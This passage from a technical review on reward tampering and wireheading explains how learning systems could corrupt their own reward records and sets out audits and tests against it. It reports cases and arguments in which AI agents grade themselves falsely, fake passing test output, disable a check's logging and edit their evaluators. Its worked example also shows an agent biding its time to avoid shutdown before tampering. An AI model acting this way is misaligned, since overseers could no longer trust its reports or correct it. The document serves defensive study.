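- action → what the counter sees → reward → total, for example by showing the counter the same can twice;
- action → the code that computes reward → reward → total;
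- action → total, by editing the file.

The last path does not appear in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams because the learners they consider don't store a total. How much this path matters depends on where the diamond is. If the robot plans for the largest possible total, the diamond is on the total itself, and an edit reaches it in one step.

If the robot plans for future rewards instead, the reviewer has to follow the arrows that leave the total. In the full loop, they lead through the write gate, memory and the goal selector to later actions and rewards. This path may not be harmless, even though it passes through the learner's own later actions. Everitt and colleagues give a rule that if every path from something to the reward passes through the learner's own decisions, the learner's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The rule doesn't apply here because it assumes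 that the learner makes those later decisions freely, in pursuit of the same reward, whereas in the loop a fixed formula chooses the goals.

In the canteen and workshop example, credits of 40 and 15 make the selector send the robot to the canteen on 73% of trips, so it collects an average of about 11.4 cans per trip. If it deleted the canteen's credit, it would go to the workshop every time and collect 15. A robot whose only goal is to collect more cans therefore has a reason to tamper with its record in a way that makes its total smaller. An alarm that checks only for suspiciously large totals would miss this tampering.

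Everitt and colleagues' own analysis includes a similar path. One of their learners evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, but knows that a corrected version of itself may later use a different one. This learner has no reason to inflate its reward, but in the grid it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would lead its later self to collect diamonds instead. They also describe designs that lack the incentive to avoid correction, which the section on changing how reward accumulates covers. Those designs generally need the reward function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the learner's own actions.

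A running total is often visible outside the learner. If the host program or a manager looks at it when allocating budget, this creates another path from the total to the budget and then to later rewards. A reviewer should draw this path even if a person, rather than code, reads the total.

### Where a learner could interfere

A diagram is less useful if it leaves out parts, and parts are easy to miss. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six points at which a learner could interfere with its own reward. The paper calls all six wireheading, a broader definition than the one used here. The examples below apply its list to the recycling robot.

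| Point of interference | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replace the number that arrives from the counter with a larger one |
| Reward function | Rewrite the code so that every step counts as a can |
| Observation | Feed the counter a recorded image of a can |
| Observation function | Alter the counter's software so that everything looks like a can |
| Belief | Edit its internal map to show a spotless building |
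| Belief update | Change how it forms beliefs so that any evidence suggests a spotless building |

Not every design is open to all six. A learner has a reason to falsify its observations only if they determine its reward, and a reason to falsify its beliefs only if its reward depends on them. Hibbard proposed belief-based reward as an answer to the delusion box, since a cleaning robot does not come to believe that a room is clean by closing its eyes. This approach requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent without one will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

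Majha and colleagues demonstrated the first four kinds in a simulated grid. An agent earned reward by finding a dispenser, but stepping on one blue square tampered with its reward or its observations. In one version, this set every later reward to about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language can store safely. Agents with little computing power did not always notice the opportunity, but they took it consistently when allowed to plan far enough ahead. This supports the idea that foresight leads agents to tamper when they can. But these agents were programmed to maximise reward, so the experiment cannot show whether training would produce an agent that does.

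A reward-accumulating learner has two more weak points: the stored total and the rewards stored with old episodes, which the goal selector adds up. Changing the reward on an old canteen trip, or deleting the trip, has the same effect on the selector as changing the total. If a reviewer protects only the file that holds the total, the episode records are still open to tampering.

### When a perfect reward is not enough

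A designer might hope to solve the problem by measuring the right thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even a perfect measure would not be enough. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the learner as reward. The learner has to work out what produces its reward, and two explanations fit everything it has seen:

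- reward equals the number on the box;
- reward equals the number the camera sees.

The learner can test these explanations by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the first explanation, the one the designer wanted the learner to adopt. No such test could refute the second, because rewards reach the learner only through the camera. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

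The argument needs six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced learner. In plain words, they are:

1. It is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations for how its surroundings work, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay for information that is worth having.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation the designer prefers.
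4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an outcome out, some sequence of actions can probably achieve it. Here the outcome is lasting control over the reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four lead to the experiment and its result. The last two are needed only for the larger conclusion that the learner would seize control of its reward and people could not prevent it. A reviewer of a modest system can therefore reject that conclusion and still have to address the experiment.

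Cohen has most doubt about three assumptions: that the agent plans rationally, that it has no bias, and that the test would lose it little reward. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gave deliberately optimistic odds that each would fail in very advanced agents whose builders had taken no special care to avoid the problem. He put the chance at 40% that rational planning fails in at least 40% of these agents, 25% that the absence of bias fails in at least 35%, and 30% that the assumption about the test fails in at least 30%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show where he thinks a design could break the argument.

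Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on what the learner deals with. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, uses a chess program as an example. "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than an explanation that involves planet Earth and a computer running a chess game, so the program would not test the second explanation. But a learner that must already understand cameras and computers for its work can represent that kind of explanation with little added complexity. Whether it can test explanations without losing much reward depends on how far ahead it plans. If it plans for only a few rewards, an experiment takes up too much of that period.

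Both considerations raise the risk of tampering for a reward-accumulating learner. It is meant to run for long periods, so information about its reward stays useful. If it is built on a language model and manages its own memory, it already works with files and stored numbers. It can also experiment without paper or a camera, by adding 1 to a goal's credit, seeing whether it chooses that goal more often, and changing the number back.

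Cohen disagrees with Everitt and colleagues, and thinks that tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for a planner that already knows the function. Such a planner applies its own fixed copy to the outcomes it predicts, so rewriting the live code would not raise its forecast. It could still gain by falsifying the observations that go into the function. If the planner instead learned to predict reward from the numbers in the record, it could also gain by editing the record, because any edit counts as reward. The reviewer can therefore check which kind of planner the learner uses. A learner that forecasts its own stored total is normally of the second kind.

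### Why the prospect of tampering is a reason to survive

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, extend the argument to the period before any tampering happens. They compare the learner to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The grown bear is strong enough to take the fish, and has no more reason to do the tricks. For a learner running on a computer, the fish is a number in a memory location. Their argument goes as follows:

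1. If the learner controlled that location, it could have the maximum reward at every step, whether or not it did what people asked.
2. People would try to stop it if they noticed.
3. So it gets the most reward by waiting until they cannot stop it.
4. To get that far, it has to stay switched on, gain resources and hide its plan.

The prospect of tampering can make staying switched on much more valuable to a learner, even before it tampers. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step, tampering earns 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Working honestly for ever gives a return of 100. If the learner tampers at once, its operators have a 90% chance of shutting it down after one step, so its expected return is 109. If it works honestly for 50 steps, after which nobody can stop it, and then tampers, its return is about 645. Staying switched on is therefore worth more than six times as much to this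 learner as to an honest one.

The result changes if the learner is less patient. With γ at 0.9, honest work gives 10, tampering at once gives 19, and waiting gives about 10.5, so the learner tampers straight away and usually gets caught. A reviewer therefore needs to know how far ahead the learner plans, because good behaviour by a patient learner is not strong evidence that it has no reason to tamper.

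Cohen argues in the interview that a learner could do further harm even after reaching the maximum reward, because it can always make its position a little safer. Raising its chance of keeping the reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is still an improvement, and a maximiser has no reason to save effort unless its designer has given it one. It might, for example, build defences against comets. This part of the argument depends on the learner really maximising over very long periods, so it would not apply to one that stopped at "good enough".

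Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as the only rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Their argument assumes a learner that already pursues reward, so it cannot show that training produces one.

### The objection that reward is not the aim

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a learner usually has no reason to tamper with its reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. When the robot later becomes capable enough to understand what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the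 button. It even has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

Training favours learners that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these need not be learners that aim at it, because during training reward always comes together with other things. If the robot gets reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, then training favours "put rubbish in the bin" exactly as strongly as "get reward". He gives the example of evolution, which selected for leaving descendants, although most people do not make that their aim. He also argues that theorems proving a learner will find the policy with the highest reward do not settle the matter, because they apply to learners that try everything, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

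Turner acknowledges that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that a learner could too if thoughts about reward happened to come before the reward and grew stronger as a result. He also accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, would wirehead. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

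Byrnes makes a version of this argument that covers planners. *Reward Function Design* explains that many learners have a critic, a component that learns to estimate how good a situation is. Such a learner uses the critic to evaluate a complicated plan, because the true reward function can't score the plan until it has been carried out. Training moves the critic's estimates towards the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, and an inventive plan such as editing the reward file is bound to be unfamiliar. The learner therefore pursues what it has learned to value, which is generally not the reward signal. This protection against tampering is strongest before the first success, because if the learner ever edits the file, by accident or while exploring, the large reward that follows trains the critic to rate editing highly.

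Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without aiming at reward. For example, a learner that gets a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times has to find out in the first few rounds what earns points, and then do more of it. This learner is deliberately pursuing reward. He also thinks the comparison with people is misleading, because people have inborn drives that they did not learn through reward.

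The two positions are partly about different kinds of learner. Turner's argument is strongest for a learner that trained on a fixed set of tasks and no longer receives reward, while Cohen's is strongest for one that still depends on reward to find out what counts as success. A reward-accumulating learner is closer to Cohen's case, since it keeps receiving rewards and acting on them for as long as it runs. *Two notions of a goal* similarly argues that an agent whose training has ended can only act on the goals it has, while a continual learner's goals are still being shaped as it pursues them. Neither argument can settle how often trained models come to seek reward, which requires the experiments discussed later.

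### What a running total does to the objection

Turner's robot does not need to represent reward, because the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network and then discards it. A reward-accumulating learner keeps a running total of its reward, and its goal selector reads that total before every choice. The designer has therefore programmed part of the link between reward and goals, whereas Turner would want evidence that training had created it.

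This closes only part of the gap, because the selector adds up past rewards and predicts nothing. The tampering arguments assume a learner that makes predictions and chooses actions for their effect on the record. A learner made only of a gate and a selector does neither, so the arguments do not apply to it.

It can still end up tampering. Suppose the robot has a third goal, tidying its files, and while tidying it accidentally adds 1,000 to that goal's credit. The canteen still has 40 and the workshop 15, so the selector now chooses tidying about 95% of the time. If the robot repeats the mistake, the share rises further. Turner accepts that an early accidental press of the button would make further presses more likely, and he recommends keeping the button away from the learner until it can model the consequences. This advice is not enough for a running total, because the selector will act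 on a false credit even if the rest of the learner understands where the credit came from.

If the design includes a planner that scores its plans by the total it expects to reach, the learner seeks reward because its designer built it to, and Turner's objection no longer applies. The learner also has a reason to resist maintenance that would reset its total. If an engineer resets a record of 400 cans, a robot that plans for future reward loses nothing, provided the reset does not change its later goals. But a robot that plans for its total loses 400, as much as it would gain from 40 trips to the canteen. This loss grows with every can it collects, so the longer it has been running, the more it would give up to prevent a reset.

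Most planners will be less extreme. Suppose Turner and Byrnes are right, and the planner has learned to care about clean floors and not about reward. It then has no reason to make the total larger, but the selector may still send it to another goal with more credit. A planner that understands this has a reason to control the total by editing the credits, so that it can go on cleaning floors. In a similar remark included in Turner's essay, Quintin Pope expects that an AI would want control of the reward button to keep others from changing its values.

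The next table shows whether the learner has a reason to tamper with its reward under each of five designs. It assumes that the learner can access the record. That depends on permissions, which need a separate check.

| Design | What an edit to the record would change | Reason to make the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing and nobody reads the total | Nothing that affects the learner | None |
| The selector reads the total, and nothing plans ahead | Which goal comes next | None, but an accidental edit can lock in |
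| The selector reads the total, and a planner seeks future reward | Which goals it pursues later | To steer itself towards goals that pay better, sometimes by lowering a credit |
| The selector reads the total, and a planner pursues what it has learned to value | Which goals it pursues later | To stop the selector from overriding those values |
| The planner scores plans by the total it expects | The score itself | To raise the total and prevent a reset |

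In the three designs with a planner, the learner has a reason to tamper only if it also predicts what an edit would do and expects to gain from it. A planner with no information about the selector cannot predict that changing a credit would change its goals. This lack of information is not a reliable safeguard in agents built on language models, because the model may be able to read the selector's code or infer the rule from its own logs.

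The Sophia system doesn't store a running total, so it doesn't exactly match any of these designs, but the premises still apply. Its controller can raise the internal reward for an easy goal, or weight internal reward more heavily against external reward, without editing any protected file. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether anything trains the controller on the combined reward.

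## Checking who can write to the reward record

A learner can tamper with its reward record only if it can influence something that feeds the record. A reviewer can check for this without determining what the learner wants, by listing every process that computes, reports, stores or edits reward and marking each one the learner can influence. The check is worth doing even for a learner that does not plan, because an accidental edit can lock in a goal as firmly as a deliberate one.

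The easiest way to make the list is to work backwards from the number that the goal selector reads. The reviewer first asks what can change that number. For the recycling robot, this might include the code that adds each reward to a goal's credit, a script that restores the file from a backup, and an engineer who sometimes resets it. The reviewer then asks what can change each of those, and continues until every branch ends either in something the robot cannot affect or in the robot itself. One branch has to end in the robot, because it could not learn from rewards that its work didn't affect, but any other branch that leads back to the robot is a fault.

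File permissions reveal only the most direct of these routes. If the robot's software runs under the same user account as the reward code, the robot can edit that code, even if the designer didn't intend it to. The robot may also influence its reward without any file permissions, by supplying a grade, a label, a log or a spoken report that a process working as intended then turns into reward.

### The EURISKO case

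The best-known early example comes from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. In his 1983 account, *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that every concept and heuristic had a numerical Worth between 0 and 1000, which reflected how useful it had been. For example, after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between an energy gun and other weapons in a war game, with little result, it cut the Worth of its energy-gun entry from 500 to 400. Worth was a stored score that steered what the program did next, although it was not a running total, since it could fall as well as rise and had a ceiling.

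EURISKO kept queues of tasks, each with a numerical rating and a list of reasons. It took the top task, checked whether the reasons still held, and put the task back if its new rating fell below the next task's. Once it had chosen a task, it preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal.

Task ratings also depended on Worth. SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, holds a log of a run on 29 March of that year. In it, a heuristic called H1 proposes work on a concept and rates the task at the average of the concept's Worth and H1's own Worth. For a concept with a Worth of 400, the rating would be 550 if H1's Worth were 700, and about 700 if H1's Worth were 999. The log also shows H1 using a heuristic's Worth to help set the Worth of a new conjecture.

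The program could delete a unit with a low Worth. Lenat (1981) recorded a run nine days earlier that includes a heuristic described as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". It looks up which units are credited with creating new ones, and deletes any creator that has a Worth of 175 or less and whose offspring have proved useless. Worth therefore affected both what stayed in memory and what the program worked on next, which are the two roles of the running total in a reward-accumulating learner.

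H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created for itself, and its Worth score quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he watched it closely. He found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 falsely added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO's ordinary method of giving credit then raised H59's Worth, without H59 overwriting the score itself. A reviewer who had checked only which heuristics could write to the Worth field would have missed this.

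Lenat does not explain how H59 arose, but the logs show that a small, unplanned change could have produced it. EURISKO made new heuristics by altering parts of old ones, often parts that it picked at random. In the run of 20 March, one such change replaced H1's name with that of a variant, H1-2, inside the code that computes a conjecture's Worth. Most changes of this kind would do nothing useful. But if a change happened to send credit to the new heuristic, that heuristic's Worth would rise, and the program would then use it more and be less likely to delete it.

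Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, but he does not report a test of how well this worked. Protecting the code is necessary, but H59 had exploited a piece of data, a name on a list. Protected code would stop that only if it also independently determined the source of each discovery.

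The equivalent in a reward-accumulating learner is the label that records which goal an episode served. If the recycling robot labels its own trips, it can label cans from the workshop as cans from the canteen. Every recorded reward would still be correct, but the canteen would get credit that belongs to the workshop.

People can write to the record too. While EURISKO was designing fleets for the war game, Lenat checked its results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the program's tournament win. Anyone in this role belongs on the reviewer's list, because the learner influences them through the results it shows them.

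The war game also illustrates a problem that the access check cannot find, because the scores were accurate and nothing had tampered with them. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting what Lenat called loopholes in the rules. In one case, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship. This suited Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but a navy that wanted usable designs would have called it reward hacking.

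For decades, outsiders had little to go on except Lenat's papers. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat guarded the program's source code and later said he had kept no copy. The code has since turned up in public archives, and *EURISKO*, by the programmer seveno4, explains how to run it, so researchers no longer have to rely on retellings.

### When the learner grades itself

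A learner that marks its own work can write to its reward, whatever the file permissions. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, work out when this makes cheating the best policy. They consider an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what it observes, not directly on the state of the world. They make three assumptions:

- One action, the manipulation, gives an expected reward of 1 in any situation.
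- Honest work gives an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
- The manipulation is always available.

An agent that manipulates at every step gets a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest any policy can get. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is always above zero. With γ at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the agent gets 10 if it always manipulates and at most 9.8 if it starts with honest work.

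This minimum gap does not depend on γ, so the agent's patience does not affect it. Patience mattered in the earlier example, where a learner might wait until its operators could not stop it, but here nobody can catch the agent or take the manipulation away. If a real system has effective monitoring, the third assumption is false and the result no longer follows.

Self-grading without monitoring fits the assumptions closely. The model produces an answer and a grade, its reward is the grade, and it can always write 1. Since a good answer graded 1 earns as much as a bad one graded 1, the reward no longer pushes the model towards good answers, though it doesn't give the model a reason to answer badly either.

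To test this, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news story in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three versions of the training:

- In *Control*, the reward was an external score for the answer.
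- In *Honest*, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade was its reward.

*Honest* and *Selfgrade* used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from letting the grade set the reward.

The effect was largest on summaries. Under *Selfgrade*, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under *Control*, both were about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 under *Selfgrade* and 0.55 under *Honest*. On film reviews, this gap was only about 0.20 under *Selfgrade*. When the grade did not affect the reward, the gap on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

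"Accuracy" for the summaries means a ROUGE score, which measures wording overlap with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so some of the 0.55 gap may come from the scale rather than overconfidence. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both use the same scale. Letting the grade set the reward widened the gap by about 0.37, and Llama's accuracy was about a quarter of what it was under *Control*.

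Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic under *Selfgrade* while inflating its grades. Correct answers earned nothing extra in this version, which counts against Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and training did not remove that ability.

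A goal selector would make uneven inflation worse. If the learner inflates grades most where quality is hardest to judge, the selector will favour goals that nobody can easily check. Inflating every grade by the same proportion would give no goal an advantage. Suppose two goals both deserve a reward of 0.5 and each starts with a credit of 10, with proportional choice and no write gate. The learner grades the clear goal correctly but gives the vague one 0.9. By the growth formula used earlier, the vague goal gets 90% of the choices after about 1,800 steps.

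In the experiment, keeping the grade out of the reward removed only about two-fifths of the gap on summaries, but left little or no inflation on the other two tasks. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they earn no reward, because the grades could still affect whether people trust it, deploy it or train on its outputs. A reviewer should therefore find out who reads the grades, even if the reward code does not use them.

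### Performance reported from memory

A learner can also influence its reward by changing what it remembers. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, considers an agent whose reward depends on a performance measure it reports from memory. The agent might find that it gets more reward by altering its memory of what it did than by acting differently.

The recycling robot would be in this position if a caretaker asked it every evening how many rooms it had cleaned and typed its answer into the record. The robot would have no access to the record, but it could change what the caretaker typed by editing its own diary and then truthfully reporting the false memory.

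DeChant proposes that agents should not be able to add, delete or change memories once they have formed them. DeChant supports this with an argument, not an experiment. The argument is stronger for a learner that accumulates reward than for most agents, because an edited memory can change the learner's next goal even if no one asks it for a report.

The rule is awkward to apply to working systems. D-MEM, for instance, reorganises related memories when something surprising happens, which a strict ban would prevent. A designer could keep the original episodes and their rewards in a log that the learner cannot change, and let the learner reorganise a copy. The selector would then have to read the log, not the copy.

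DeChant also accepts that an agent has to shape its memories when it first forms them, so the rule does not stop an agent from writing a false record. An agent that summarises its own attempts, as in MemRL, can leave out a failure or describe it as a success. This is tolerable if a separate process attaches the reward and the goal label, but not if anything computes the reward from the summary.

Another of DeChant's principles is that users should be able to add and delete memories, for example to protect their privacy. He acknowledges some tension between this and the ban on the agent editing its memories. The users' editing tool belongs on the reviewer's list, because a learner that can call it, or persuade a user to call it, can edit its memories despite the ban.

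### When the evaluator is in the workspace

Agents that write software often work in the same folder as the program that scores them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how such an agent behaves when asked to improve a machine-learning model. The agent could edit any file in its workspace, including the script that calculated the model's score. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of short texts.

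Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of cheating. An agent could tamper with the evaluator, or its training code could read off-limits test data. To defend against tampering, they calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluator outside the workspace. To defend against leaks, they blocked access to the test data during training. They ran a scripted attacker that always tried both kinds of cheating, as well as "natural" agents whose prompt asked only for a better score.

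| Defence | Scripted tampering | Scripted use of test data | Natural runs with a compromised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Clean copy of the evaluator | Always failed | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Always succeeded | Always failed | 50% |
| Both | Always failed | Always failed | 0% |

The natural agents tried to change the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to use the test data. Using the clean copy raised their median running time by about 25–31%. Running both defences added about 2% to the running time of a control agent that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the natural agents' extra rounds of evaluation, each of which needed more checks.

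The 50% figure counts any attempt to edit the evaluation script or change how it reported the score, so it does not show that the agents meant to cheat. It also pools equal numbers of runs from two types of agent. The rate was 50% for both language models tested, which is what would happen if one type of agent edited the evaluator in every run and the other never did. The figure may therefore reflect how the researchers set up the agents more than any general tendency. Both models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, were also small and are now old.

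The evidence for the defence is firmer because it does not depend on what the agents were trying to do. Atinafu and Cohen write in their abstract that locking the evaluator eliminated attempts to tamper, but in their results section they report only that no attempt succeeded. The narrower result is what the design should achieve, since an agent can still edit the copy of the evaluator in its workspace, but the edit does not affect the score. A reviewer who sees such an edit in the logs should treat it as a warning even though it did no harm.

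To detect tampering, Atinafu and Cohen recorded changes to the evaluator, logged which files each run opened, and compared the reported score with the trusted one. This method raised no false alarms in 960 runs with the control agent. But in 11 of the 240 control runs without any defence, the two scores differed although nobody had edited the evaluator or read the test data. A mismatch in scores therefore warrants investigation but does not prove tampering. They also warn that their file log, which runs in the same process as the agent's code, can miss files opened by other programs that the code starts. A log of access to the reward record should therefore run separately from the learner's code.

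*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and gets a score for each new version. The agent sometimes produced text that looked like a tool's output, such as a set of passing tests, without having run the tool. The researchers wrote a check that looked for special markers in the agent's logs, and asked the agent to fix the fault. One version got a perfect score without fixing it, by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions told it not to. Preventing the agent from editing the check would not have helped, because the check relied on a log that the agent's own code produced.

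### An access table

The table below is for a hypothetical version of the recycling robot that writes notes on its trips and grades them. A separate program, the reward service, computes each reward from the depot scale. The goal selector also runs outside the robot's control and can read the credits but not change them. Each cell shows the permitted actions. "EMPTY" marks a cell where any entry is a fault.

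| Part of the reward path | Robot, its tools and any code it writes | Reward service | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans in the sack | Collects them | – | – |
| Depot scale | EMPTY | Reads it | Calibrate it |
| Code that computes reward | EMPTY | Runs it | Change it with a colleague's approval |
| Goal label on each trip | EMPTY | Copies it from the selector | Correct it and log the change |
| Reward stored with each trip | EMPTY | Writes it once | Correct it and log the change |
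| Credits and running total | EMPTY | Adds to them | Reset them and log the change |
| Robot's notes on each trip | Writes them | EMPTY | Read or delete them |
| Robot's grade for each trip | Writes it | EMPTY | Read it |
| Log of changes | EMPTY | Adds entries | Read it |

A reviewer should test the empty cells rather than rely on the design document. For the robot's column, this means trying each change from the robot's account and through every tool it can call. For the reward service, the reviewer can alter a note or a grade and check that the reward stays the same. For the staff column, the reviewer needs to interview staff, because if they read the robot's grade before they correct a reward, the grade can influence the record through them.

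The robot's cell in the first row has to stay filled, because the robot's job is to collect cans. It could still fill its sack with something heavier than cans, and every entry in the record would then give the correct weight for a sack of the wrong things.

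## Testing whether the memory gate preserves exploits

A reward record can fill up with exploits even if nobody has altered it, because a write gate that stores high-reward episodes checks only the reward. If the recycling robot tips out its sack and counts the same cans twice, a trip that should earn 10 earns 20. The gate stores that trip because its reward is the highest so far. The stored episode raises the goal's credit, and it also describes what the robot did, so the robot can look up the trick and repeat it.

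The same gate tends to discard caution. Suppose the robot can cross the workshop quickly or slowly. A fast trip brings in 10 cans, but the robot hits someone on one fast trip in a hundred, and the designer has set the reward for such a trip at −200. A slow trip brings in 9 cans and never hurts anyone. Fast trips earn 7.9 on average, so slow trips are better.

Now suppose the gate stores only trips that earn at least the average of those already stored. Memory starts with ten uneventful trips of each kind, so the average is 9.5. Every uneventful fast trip passes, while every slow trip fails, as does every collision, at −200. Memory fills with fast trips that earned 10 each, and the gate discards both the slow trips and the collisions that would justify driving slowly. A gate that stored surprising events would at least keep the collisions.

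### Planting an exploit

To find out whether a particular gate does this, a reviewer can plant an exploit and see whether the learner keeps using it. The exploit has to pay more than honest work, and a program has to be able to detect its use without guessing at motives. A file that contains the answer to the task works well, because a log can record every time the learner opens it. The reviewer then puts the learner through many runs, each a series of similar tasks, under three conditions:

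- *Memory on.* The learner keeps whatever its gate stores.
- *Memory off.* The learner starts every task with nothing from earlier ones. For an agent built on a language model, this means clearing the conversation and any notes in its workspace as well as the database.
- *Memory wiped midway.* The learner keeps its memory for half of the tasks, and then the reviewer deletes it.

In each run, the reviewer finds the first task in which the exploit worked and compares how often the learner used it before and after that task. For example, a learner that first succeeds on task 4 of 10 and then uses the exploit on every later task has one success in the first four tasks and six in the last six.

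The memory-off condition is essential because the exploit rate can appear to rise after a first exploit even if the learner remembers nothing. Suppose half of the runs use a model that exploits 80% of the time, and half use one that exploits 5% of the time. The first task is exploited in 42.5% of all runs. Among those runs, 76% also exploit the second task, because most of them use the first model. Analysing each model separately helps, but runs of the same model can differ too, for instance because some contain harder tasks.

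Wiping the learner's memory shows whether the exploit is stored there. If the learner used the exploit on most tasks before the wipe and returns to its original rate afterwards, its memory was responsible. If it keeps using the exploit as often, the reviewer should look for another store, such as a notes file that the wipe missed or, if training continues while the learner runs, the model's own parameters.

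These three conditions test the memory as a whole. To test the gate, the reviewer needs a fourth condition, in which the gate stores the same number of episodes but picks them at random. The simplest measure compares the share of stored episodes that contain the exploit with the share of all episodes that do. If the learner used the exploit in 5% of its episodes, but 30% of the stored episodes contain it, the gate has concentrated exploits sixfold.

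The reviewer should keep the goal fixed. Otherwise the goal selector may send the learner back to the goal with the exploit more and more often, as in the two-goal calculation, and the results will mix that effect with the effect of memory. The reviewer may also want to record how well the learner does the task honestly, since turning memory off can lower performance but does not always do so. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents with and without memory of their earlier reflections. Memory usually helped, but one model did slightly better without it on the puzzle game Sokoban, which the paper links to a build-up of mistaken beliefs.

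### Ten games with the answer in a file

The closest published experiment to this test is in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, gives a language model a text game to play and a simulated file system to explore. Some of the files contain planted exploits, and the software records when the model uses one.

To study memory, Roth and colleagues used Wordle, in which the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word. They hid the answer in a file. Each run had ten consecutive games, and the model kept the full record of its earlier games. They did 20 runs each with GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, which never used the exploit in this set-up.

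The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found and used the file. Once a model had used it, it almost certainly did so again. The rate of use after a first use was well above the overall rate. The overall rate includes those later games, so the difference between the rates before and after a first use must be even larger.

A separate part of the benchmark gives a rough idea of how rare first uses can be. It covered eleven different games with hidden answers, and each run lasted only three rounds. GPT-5-Codex opened an answer file in 23.6% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%.

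Sorting alone could hardly explain near-certain repetition unless some runs had been almost certain to exploit from the start, which the delay before the first use makes unlikely. But the experiment had no memory-off runs and no memory wipe. It also had no gate, because the model kept everything. A gate that stored only wins would probably have kept the exploit too, since reading the answer consistently raised the models' chances of winning.

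Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive", but nothing in the experiment resembles Redish's mechanism, in which value rises with each dose. They also argue that repetition suggests deliberate exploitation. In one trace, Gemini noted that a decrypted file had helped in the previous game and set out to test whether the same approach would work again. However, the basic instructions allowed the models to use the file system and did not forbid opening particular files, so some models may not have regarded this as cheating. In single-game runs that explicitly banned hacks, the models used exploits less often but did not stop.

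### Agents that learn from their own record

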